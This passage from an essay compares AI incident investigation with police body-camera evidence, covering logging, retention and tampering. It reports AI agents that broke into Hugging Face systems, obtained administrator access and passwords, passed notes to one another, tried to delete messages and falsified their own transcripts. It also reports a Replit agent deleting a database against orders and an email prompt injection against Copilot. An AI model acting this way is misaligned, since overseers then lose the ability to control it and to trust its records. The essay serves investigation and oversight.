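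Adopting a recommendation may not solve the problem either. Portland's forty hours of training won praise across the country, but recruits took it before they had enough experience to make sense of it, and it lacked realistic role play. The city learned of these weaknesses because it had outsiders examine later encounters with people in crisis. No one has clearly shown that learning reviews reduce the use of force. Thacher acknowledges that departments usually introduce them along with other reforms, and that deadly force is too rare for a fall in the numbers to mean much.

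Each recommendation should at least have a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a result that an outsider can check. The organisation should publish its progress and give reasons for any recommendation it rejects. In Seattle, the public can follow proposals made to the police on the Office of Inspector General's *Recommendation Tracker*. According to the office's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its staff also check every year whether the police have acted on them.

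Even Seattle has trouble completing its reviews. After a disputed police response to an event in May 2025, a panel of residents and police identified 66 contributing factors. Westside Seattle's *Seattle enters new era of police oversight as 13-Year federal supervision ends* reports that the process ended before the panel could settle all its recommendations, because a panellist had broken the ground rules. The inspector general's office published its own analysis instead.

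AI companies can face stricter tests than police departments because investigators can repeat the situation that went wrong. In the pharmacy case, they could slip known bad merges into the queue each month and count how many the pharmacists approved. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts is also specific enough that an outsider with the alert records could count how often staff missed the deadline and let the work continue.

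## Which records an investigation needs and how long to keep them

An outsider needs the alert records to count missed deadlines, and needs the model and everything it had read to rerun an incident. This evidence will exist only if someone decides to store it before anything goes wrong, and many organisations don't. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that its customers lack logs of prompts, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions.

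*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, brought the idea of a flight recorder into this field. It proposed that every robot carry a device that continuously stores what its sensors pick up and the relevant parts of its internal state. A flight recorder stores a fixed list of measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, and engineers know what each one means. It is harder to decide what to record for an AI agent, because the agent may read any web page and run any program its permissions allow, and nobody can list in advance what will matter.

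### What to store

Two papers try to specify which records investigators need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer trained and set up the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Investigators judge these errors from the agent's behaviour, without assuming it has a humanlike mind. The paper matches each type of record to the causes it can reveal.

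*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts and focuses on agents that an attacker has compromised. It adds records of the agent's memory, who delegated a task to whom, and messages between agents. The table is based mainly on these two lists.

| Record | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and which other copies may share the fault; also needed for a rerun |
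| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every task) | Whether the instructions encouraged the act or failed to rule it out |
| Context at each step (all the text the model could draw on) | What information the agent had when it acted, including instructions planted by an attacker |
| Chain of thought | False assumptions, plans and doubts that the agent wrote down |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and what it got back |
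| Timestamps | The order of events, and how long anyone had to step in |
| Permissions and identity | What the agent could have done, and under whose authority it acted |
| Human approvals | What the person saw on the screen, and how quickly they agreed |
| Messages between agents | Where an idea or instruction started and how it spread |
| Memory, with every change | When a false or malicious note got in, perhaps weeks earlier |
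| Change log for the whole system | Whether the behaviour began with an update |

Some causes leave almost no trace in the conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa when users had asked about other things. Their transcripts showed the strange answers but not the cause, which was a change to the system prompt. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Investigators would need the change log to test that.

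The context is the most valuable record and the hardest to store. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and each step adds 500 words to the context. Saving the whole context at every step would take 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 250 million words, while saving each addition once would take only 500,000. But agent software often shortens or drops older text to make room, so the smaller log must also list which pieces the model still had at each step.

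In a case like the Replit deletion, that list could show who has to fix what. If the order to change nothing was still in the context when the agent deleted the database, the agent disregarded it. If the software had already dropped the order, retraining the model would be the wrong fix.

Investigators need one record of what an agent was permitted to do and another of what it did, because the two can differ a great deal. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction for autonomy, since a company may have designed an agent to wait for approval and then let it run without any. They also want to know which identity the agent used for each tool call. An agent that deletes a file with an administrator's account has different permissions from one that uses its own, and the use of the administrator's account points to whoever allowed it.

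Even a complete log of actions can be hard to interpret. A browser agent's log might record where on the page the agent clicked, but not that the "approve" button was there. Ezell and colleagues want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Mismatched clocks can also make the order of events look wrong. In the pharmacy case from the previous section, the pharmacist took two seconds to approve the merge. If the clocks on two computers were three seconds apart, the agent could appear to have merged the records before she agreed.

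A crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. Outsiders can't tell from the public reports whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues think the email, the intermediate prompts and the chain of thought could help settle this, and that documents about Microsoft's filters would help judge whether its fix was adequate.

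Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether investigators identify causes more accurately with all these records than with half of them.

### A log that reveals tampering

The people who hold the records may want to change them, and an agent may be able to change them too. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked entries in their own transcripts. Engineers can make such changes easier to detect with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a different text should give a different one. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is calculated from its text and the previous entry's hash, so it also depends on all earlier entries.

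A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Count a as 1, b as 2 and so on up to z as 26, and add up the letters in an entry. Then add seven times the previous hash and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, the hash is just the letter total. The pharmacy agent's log might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | read both records | 155 | 155 | 155 |
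| 2 | addresses differ | 142 | 7 × 155 + 142 = 1,227 | 227 |
| 3 | pharmacist approved | 205 | 7 × 227 + 205 = 1,794 | 794 |
| 4 | merged records | 134 | 7 × 794 + 134 = 5,692 | 692 |

Now suppose someone at the pharmacy chain changes the second entry to "addresses match", so that the agent seems to have missed the problem and the pharmacist looks less careless. The letter total falls to 139. Since 7 × 155 + 139 = 1,224, the hash should now be 224, but the log still contains 227. Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch.

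The forger could replace 227 with 224, but then the third hash in the log, 794, would be wrong. It should be 773, because 7 × 224 + 205 = 1,773. Correcting it would make the fourth hash wrong too, since that should then be 545 instead of 692.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash to the end, so that the forged log is consistent. To catch the forgery, someone outside the company must already hold a copy of a later hash from the original log. If the pharmacy chain had sent 692 to a regulator on the night of the merge, the regulator could tell that a log ending in 545 had been changed. Publishing the hash also works. In 1995, Surety, a company that certifies digital records, began printing a hash every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.

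The toy hash would not stop a determined forger, because any anagram of "addresses differ" has the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody has publicly produced two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even then, the chain doesn't prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the software wrote "pharmacist approved" when no one had approved anything, the false entry would still pass the hash check. If the software had never recorded the agent's warning about the addresses, the remaining three entries would still form a valid chain. The newest entries can also disappear unnoticed if no outsider holds a hash calculated after them.

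Investigators can find some false or missing entries by comparing the log with records someone else made, such as the hospital's files or the logs of a network gateway. Hash chains take little computing power and are worth having, but they mainly protect against later changes to the log, and a company that wants to hide something has more to gain from never recording it than from altering the log.

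### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or deploy them to keep the logs for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has delayed these requirements until December 2, 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

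An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside these rules. The Act is also vague about what the logs of covered systems must contain. It lists specific items only for remote biometric identification, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't mention tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. A company could keep its logs for the full six months and still be unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

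Six months may also be too short for slow attacks. Someone can plant false information in an agent's memory a little at a time, and the first log entries may be deleted before anyone notices a pattern. By contrast, the Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls these "super intelligence" agents, because that is now the government's preferred term for AI. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing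 for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the guidance as the most detailed from the federal government so far on securing the environments in which companies test models.

The document sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence is the fifth practice, under "respond", but some of the preparation also affects the evidence. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which stops agents from leaving notes for one another as OpenAI's agents did. Discarding a machine could also destroy evidence of an incident, so a company that follows this advice needs to copy the records elsewhere first. The agencies also recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could give investigators a second record to compare with the agent's own log.

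In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. If the agent was following instructions planted by an attacker, its actions don't count as uninstructed, so a company can't tell whether it has had a control incident unless it has stored the agent's context. The agencies also want organisations to set criteria for near misses, in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur. To learn from near misses, companies have to keep transcripts of runs in which nothing bad happened.

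Officials still consider the subject unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people and mentions monitoring and evidence collection among upcoming activities.

Separate guidance for federal agencies' ordinary computer logs is more exact about how long to keep them. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, describes a baseline in which agencies can search logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. Some records also need storage that nobody can alter, because they may become evidence. CISA warns that a log can be useless if it arrives too late, has unreliable timestamps or has been reduced to summaries.

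That last warning applies especially to AI companies. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data. CISA treats AI output generated from a log as derived data and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original record. If a developer kept only its monitor's summaries, investigators could not check whether the monitor was right.

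### The case against keeping everything

Most people who talk to an AI system will never be involved in an incident, but a rule to keep everything would cover their conversations anyway. They ask about illnesses, debts and divorces, often assuming they can delete the conversation afterwards. Storing these conversations creates a risk even if no investigator reads them.

A copyright case showed how quickly that assumption can fail. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft and worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. The order covered users of the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who reached the models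 through their own software. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise users and customers with zero-retention agreements.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June. The two sides later agreed that, as of September 26, OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations but still had to keep those it had already saved. In a separate dispute in the same case, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

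The judge had good reason to act, since nobody can recover a conversation after its deletion. But the order covered a huge number of people who had no connection with the newspaper. It is a poor model for an AI incident, where investigators usually know at least the model and the approximate dates, and can ask for a much narrower hold. The order also shows that safety investigators won't be the only people who want these records, since anyone who sues a company may be able to demand the conversations it has stored.

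Under a zero-retention contract, the developer stores none of a customer's inputs and outputs unless the law requires it, so some conversations are unavailable to investigators. These contracts suit customers such as hospitals and law firms, whose clients' secrets would otherwise be stored on another company's computers. Ezell and colleagues accept that full investigations may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that developers be strict about who qualifies.

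The customer can still keep its own log. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends recording everything in the harness, the software that assembles each context and passes on each tool call. A hospital could do this without sending patients' details elsewhere for storage. But developers often don't show customers the full chain of thought, so the most useful evidence about why an agent acted may be lost.

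Trade secrets are a weaker reason to delete records, because a company can store a transcript without publishing it. The risk of exposure comes later, when someone decides what to include in a report. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could compromise a company's agent purely to trigger an incident report that reveals the company's secrets. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk if the regulator could keep them secure.

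The risk of a breach is more serious. Long-term logs collect customers' documents, working passwords and other things a thief would want. The list in *Beyond Predictable Paths* includes the authentication tokens that agents use to log in to other systems. A company could store a hash of each token instead, which would let investigators match the token to an account but not log in with it. The company should also keep logs where agents can't reach them, since OpenAI's agents accessed passwords in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

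A company can erase personal data, such as a patient's name, without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only hashes and the text is stored separately. The remaining text can still be verified. The company should add a long random number to each piece of text before calculating its hash, and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess the name and check the guess against the hash.

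### How long is long enough

A retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. Police departments have had to choose one for body-camera footage, which raises privacy and cost concerns similar to those raised by AI records. Most of the footage shows nothing important, but some shows people in great distress. State rules therefore tend to set a longer period for footage of certain events than for ordinary footage.

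| Rule or practice | Ordinary records | Records of a known incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois body-camera law | 90 days, then deletion | At least two years |
| California's recommended practice for body cameras | At least 60 days | At least two years |
| US federal agencies' computer logs | Searchable for six months, retrievable for a year | Unalterable storage where needed as evidence |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | At least six months, once the rules apply | No fixed longer period for logs |
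| Anthropic's terms for business customers in May 2025 | 30 days | Up to two years for detected breaches of its usage policies |

Illinois requires departments to destroy ordinary footage after 90 days, which protects the people on camera. To preserve evidence, departments must keep footage longer if, for example, an officer used force or someone complained. California recommends that departments permanently keep logs of who viewed or deleted footage. AI companies should do the same with transcripts, because the logs take up little space and an investigator could use them to tell whether a missing transcript had expired on schedule or someone had removed it early.

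Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs them. They also recommend keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

Unlike a police shooting, an AI incident can go unnoticed for months. A police department knows about a shooting at once and has time to mark the footage before it is deleted, but Anthropic's staff did not find the transcripts of its January 2026 incident until August. Under a 30-day retention period, the transcripts would have been deleted long before then, and the EU's six-month minimum would not have guaranteed that they were kept. The federal baseline of one year would have been long enough.

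Those transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, so they contain no customer's private conversations, although they may contain data from systems the agent broke into. The privacy objection is therefore weak for the runs that caused the most serious known incidents of 2026. Developers could reasonably keep test and training transcripts for at least two years, and ordinary customer conversations for about 30 days. They could keep transcripts from agents that can spend money, change medical records or alter a live database for perhaps six months to a year. They should keep records of a known incident until every investigation and lawsuit has ended. They should also keep the model itself for as long as the transcripts.

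These periods are guesses, because nobody has good figures on how long incidents take to be discovered. If 95 per cent of serious incidents were discovered within four months, keeping customers' logs for a year would put many people's privacy at risk for little benefit. If a third took longer than six months, the EU minimum would clearly be too short.

Companies can't tell how long to keep records just by looking at their past cases. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within 30 days and the other half later. A company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days will be able to confirm most of the early half and very few of the rest. Most of its confirmed cases will then be ones that came to light within 30 days, so 30 days will seem like enough.

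A better method would be to keep a random sample of customers' runs for two or three years, with their consent, and search it again whenever monitoring improves. Researchers could count how many incidents each extra month of storage revealed. Serious incidents are rare, so a small sample might contain none. The developers' much larger collections of test transcripts would probably be more informative at first.

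Investigators could also publish how long each incident took to discover and which records had expired by then. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board did something like this with cockpit voice recorders, which had to keep only the last two hours of sound. It counted the investigations in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant audio, including its investigation of the door panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. Four months later, Congress raised the requirement to 25 hours.

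## How records go missing, are withheld or are altered

A long retention period doesn't help if the camera was off or if the people who hold the footage won't release it. Investigators may lack a reliable record because nobody made one, or because someone lost, withheld or altered it. These problems have different remedies. A police department can get nearly all its officers to switch on their cameras, for instance, and still refuse to show anyone the footage.

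### Records nobody made

The Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021) describes a review by the police department's inspector general of 53 serious uses of force, 33 of them shootings. Of the 218 officers who had cameras and should have switched them on, seven never did and another 41 did so late without a good reason. The late recordings may have begun after the moment investigators most needed to see.

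Other places may do much worse. In Suffolk County, New York, officers broke the body camera rules in more than half of the internal affairs cases that the county's Human Rights Commission reviewed, as O'Keeffe reports in *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (2026). Internal affairs cases usually begin with a complaint or a suspicion, so violations could be less common on an ordinary shift.

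Some officers have no camera. In August 2026 PBS reported that no body camera had recorded either of two recent shootings by officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In one, an officer killed a Houston homebuilder who was driving to work. ICE said it expected to equip everyone in the field with cameras by the end of the month.

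Officers who have cameras vary widely in how often they activate them. *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras* (Lawrence, McClure and colleagues, 2019) followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, through their first six months with cameras in 2015. Individual activation rates ranged from 0 to 72 per cent, and the average rose from 3 to 54 per cent over the period.

Rules about when to switch on cameras also affect how often officers use them. *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022) reports that Phoenix police switched on their cameras in about 40 per cent of incidents when they had to do so on arrival, and in about 73 per cent after the department told them to do it on the way. Some of that increase could be officers getting used to the cameras, as they apparently did in Anaheim. But the Phoenix researchers examined more than 146,000 incidents and considered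 many other influences, and policy still mattered most. This is plausible, because an officer who has just arrived at a fight has more urgent things to do.

Gaps in an AI agent's logs come from what an engineer chose to store, rather than from an officer's distraction during a fight, so they tend to affect every run at once. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the agents' individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available.

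METR therefore had to estimate when each action happened. Agents sometimes saw the current time while they worked, often in a reply from a website they weren't supposed to reach. METR used those moments as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00, took nine actions and then saw 14:10, METR would put one action at each minute from 14:01 to 14:09.

To test the method, METR hid times it knew and predicted them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. METR acknowledges that these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times cluster together. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to show when the attack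 on Hugging Face escalated, but often not to show which of two agents had an idea first. OpenAI could have made these estimates unnecessary by storing a timestamp with each action.

### Records someone lost

In spring 2021, a Dallas city employee moving police files between storage systems permanently deleted more than 20 terabytes of them, apparently by mistake. The deleted files included photographs, video and case notes. The city didn't tell the district attorney until August, although prosecutors were still relying on files that no longer existed.

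Surviving footage is also of little use if nobody reviews it properly. In 2017 the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin went to arrest a 14-year-old boy who was lying on his bedroom floor. Chauvin hit him on the head with a flashlight several times, pinned him to the wall by his throat, and then knelt on his neck or back for more than 15 minutes. Body cameras recorded it, and prosecutors later wrote that the footage showed far more violence than Chauvin had described in his report. The US Department of Justice reported in 2023 that police commanders learned what had happened only in 2020, after Chauvin had killed George Floyd. It blamed poor supervision and a failed force investigation.

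The same investigation shows how hard it is to count missing reports. Minneapolis police reported 197 neck restraints between 2016 and August 2022, and the Department of Justice identified one more that they hadn't reported. Its investigators had little chance of finding others, because they drew their sample of less-lethal force, which included neck restraints until 2020, from incidents that officers had reported. The single unreported case is therefore weak evidence that reporting was nearly complete.

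Engineers can destroy evidence while making a sensible repair. According to METR, OpenAI erased every message on the agents' board when it replaced the compromised Artifactory server on July 6, 2026. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage the day before, so it may still have a copy. But METR saw only one transcript from before July 6 and none of the messages from the previous ten days. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

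The later transcripts were also incomplete. An agent's working environment sometimes restarted from an earlier state, erasing both the record of what the agent had done since then and its memory of doing it. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted that it didn't remember sending them. METR estimates that records of 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board were lost this way. Other transcripts end too early. METR traced three messages to agents whose transcripts had stopped between 30 minutes and three and a half hours before the messages appeared.

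### Records someone withheld

Police departments often refuse to publish footage they have. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, examined the 101 killings by American police in June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released it in only 33 cases. ProPublica requested the video in the other 46. It was refused or got no reply in 26 cases and was told to pay in 14, including nearly $16,000 in one case. Six departments eventually handed over the video for free.

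A release policy doesn't guarantee that footage will be released on time, or at all. New York's police department is supposed to publish footage within 30 days of a critical incident. ProPublica found that the department had published footage of 64 out of 380 such incidents and had met the deadline twice.

Departments can also mislead people by choosing what to release. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) describes the first killing that a New York police body camera recorded. In September 2017, officers went to check on Miguel Richards, whose landlord hadn't seen him for weeks. They found him standing still in his bedroom with a small folding knife, and 15 minutes later they shot him. Within about a week, the department posted a compilation from four officers' cameras and said it let viewers see the event "as a totality", but it had not released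 all the footage. Richards's father watched some of the footage at the district attorney's office and didn't think it showed that the officers had to shoot.

An internal ICE policy gives the agency the final say on whether to release footage of incidents involving its officers, according to the Washington Examiner's *ICE policy under Trump prohibits automatic release of body camera footage* (2026).

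Some reasons for delaying a video's release are legitimate. A witness who has seen the video may repeat what it shows instead of describing what they remember, and a victim's family may not want strangers to watch it. But a department that publishes its own edited version during an investigation can't easily argue that publishing the rest of the video would ruin the case.

These police figures measure what the public could see. Department investigators and prosecutors usually had the footage all along. In AI cases, the company may be withholding records from the investigator.

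On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed video to several groups of officials but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw only the part before the car pulled over. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging.

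California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Better recording would have changed nothing, because the video was intact throughout, but a duty to hand over the complete file, rather than describe it or play it on a call, probably would have made a difference.

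In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. When he and her family sued, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company told them it did not have the detailed crash data. The plaintiffs hired an outside expert, who recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla afterwards located the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy and had not tried to hide anything.

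In August 2025, a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. No one can say how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. The plaintiffs were fortunate to have a wrecked car to examine, but an AI agent that runs in a developer's data centre leaves outsiders nothing comparable.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the records. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, though press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its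 software was at fault.

The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Claude was involved, the record of what it read and wrote is presumably on military systems that Anthropic, the company best able to interpret it, can't access. An investigator would need the deployer's records as well as the developer's help, and in a war the deployer has reason to refuse, both because of secrecy law and to avoid embarrassment.

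### Records someone altered

Some police officers now use AI to write the first draft of a report, often from body camera audio. The officer corrects the draft and signs it. If the software then discards the draft, nobody can tell which statements came from the officer and which came from the AI. Axon, which makes body cameras, designed its Draft One software to discard drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had said this was meant to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches".

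The missing draft matters because officers don't catch every mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, researchers told the software that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the software wrote that the victim had refused to go. The researchers also gave experienced officers reports containing planted errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. Nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text, and they might take more care in a real case. But an officer who misses such an error will sign the report and may later repeat the error in court.

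California responded with SB 524, a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. When AI helps write a report, the police department must disclose this in the report and keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final version. It must also record who used the software and which footage the software drew on. The first draft will show whether the AI or the officer introduced a statement, though not whether the statement is true.

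In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. A hash-chained log would not have exposed this, because the entries were false when they were written.

### A second record

Investigators therefore need another record, such as a network gateway's log, that the same failure can't affect. The agent must not be able to change that record, even if it takes over the machine it is working on.

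METR could check the transcripts against messages that agents had written on a message board, because OpenAI had stored the two separately. But the board wasn't fully out of the agents' reach. By July 19 agents had administrator permissions on the system that hosted it, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks changes to the board were unlikely but can't rule them out.

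### Checking whether the records are complete

When investigators have two records of the same events, they can draw items at random from one and look for them in the other. The proportion they fail to find estimates how much is missing from the second. This works only if the sample comes from a source other than the one they are checking, which is why a sample of reported force in Minneapolis revealed so little about unreported force.

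METR did this on its last visit to OpenAI, when it traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. The AI model that searched the transcripts found the exact action behind 93 of the messages, and only the agent behind the other six. (METR's detailed breakdown lists seven of these, so its figures add up to 101, but the error is too small to matter.) METR concluded that it had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

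A different 100 messages would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n*. Here it is √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 2.6 percentage points. The true figure is normally within two standard errors of the estimate, here between 88 and 98 per cent. This approximation is less accurate near 100 per cent, and an exact calculation gives 86 to 97 per cent. The table shows the exact range for each check on OpenAI's transcripts.

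| Check | Messages sampled | Found | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, second visit: agent behind each message about the attack | 15 | 3 | 4–48 per cent |
| OpenAI's repeat of that check | About 300 | About 25 per cent | 20–30 per cent |
| METR, third visit: exact action | 100 | 93 | 86–97 per cent |
| METR, third visit: agent | 100 | 99 | 94.6–100 per cent |

The sample of 15 was tiny, but enough to show that most of the activity was probably missing. The last row is slightly weaker than METR suggests. METR believes the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95 per cent" of the activity on the board, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish that.

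The width of the range depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the board. Halving it takes four times as many messages, so a sample of 400 would have narrowed the range around the 93 per cent figure to about 2.5 points either way. The larger sample would have taken little extra work because a model was doing the searching.

A larger sample doesn't make up for a poor search, though. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for the same 15 messages and found the agents behind six of them, twice as many as METR had. A model can also match a message to the wrong agent, which would make the transcripts seem more complete than they are.

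Random sampling is also a poor way to catch someone who removes only the worst evidence. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If somebody had deleted the transcripts behind the ten most damaging messages, a random sample of 100 messages would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of the ten. To detect such deletions, investigators have to start from the most serious events. For example, they could take each break-in recorded in Hugging Face's own logs and look for the agent that carried it out.

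### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The best evidence is for rules that require people to start recording before anything has happened. Phoenix's activation rate nearly doubled after such a rule change, and one of the study's authors told Hahne that it had reached about 90 per cent by 2022.

Automatic activation takes the decision to record away from the officer. *Federal Law Enforcement* (October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concludes that ICE could be more confident of getting the footage its policy requires if cameras started automatically, for instance when an officer switches on a car's emergency lights. This is plausible, but GAO does not measure the effect, and a trigger tied to emergency lights would not work for an officer on foot. ICE also has no performance goals for judging whether its cameras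 are useful, such as a goal for how often investigators use the footage in force cases.

Automatic recording is easier for AI. The software can start the log before the agent takes its first step and stop the agent if the log fails. A developer could test this by breaking the log on purpose and checking that the agent stops.

Legal duties to preserve records have worked less consistently. American companies have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *Benavides*, the data survived on Tesla's servers, but the plaintiffs got it only after their own expert had proved that it existed. A company that has to keep a file can still fail to look for it, so investigators should be able to ask which systems the company searched and how. California's rule on first drafts is more precise because it specifies which record to keep and for how long, but it is too new for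 anyone to know how well police departments comply.

When a party loses evidence, a court can also punish it by assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt its case, which is called an adverse inference. In federal civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to assume this about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. That intent is hard to prove when the records are gone. Colorado went further for police in 2020 by letting investigators and civil courts infer that footage would have shown misconduct if an officer fails to switch on a camera as the law requires.

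A rule like Colorado's could give AI developers a strong reason to keep the transcripts they would least like to show. But there seems to be little evidence so far that Colorado's rule has made officers record more. Such a rule is also more useful for deciding who is liable than for preventing similar harm, because an investigator who assumes the worst about a missing transcript still doesn't know what the agent did.

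## What body-camera studies show about recorded evidence

Even a complete recording may do less good than people expect. Supporters of body-worn cameras hoped that officers and the public would behave better on film, that complaints would end in clearer decisions, and that people who disagreed about an encounter could settle the matter by watching it. Studies have found no consistent effect on how much force officers use. Cameras probably help investigators decide complaints, though researchers have studied this less. People who watch the same recording often still disagree about the encounter.

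### The Rialto trial

The experiment that made police body cameras widely known began in February 2012 in Rialto, a California city of about 100,000 people, and ran for a year. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) describe randomly dividing 988 police shifts into 489 with cameras and 499 without. (Farrar was the city's police chief.) All 54 front-line officers took part, so the same people worked both kinds of shift. On camera shifts, they had to film almost every encounter and tell people they were being filmed.

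Officers reported 17 uses of force on the shifts without cameras and 8 on the shifts with them. This result, often remembered as a halving, rests on 25 incidents. If cameras made no difference and each incident was equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Only one of the researchers' two tests found a statistically significant difference.

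The complaint figures are even better known, but they are weaker evidence. Rialto received 24 complaints in the year before the trial and three during it. Two of those three came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without, so the randomised comparison doesn't show that cameras reduced complaints. Complaints had also fallen from 51 to 24 the year before anyone wore a camera, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from whatever else was changing in the department.

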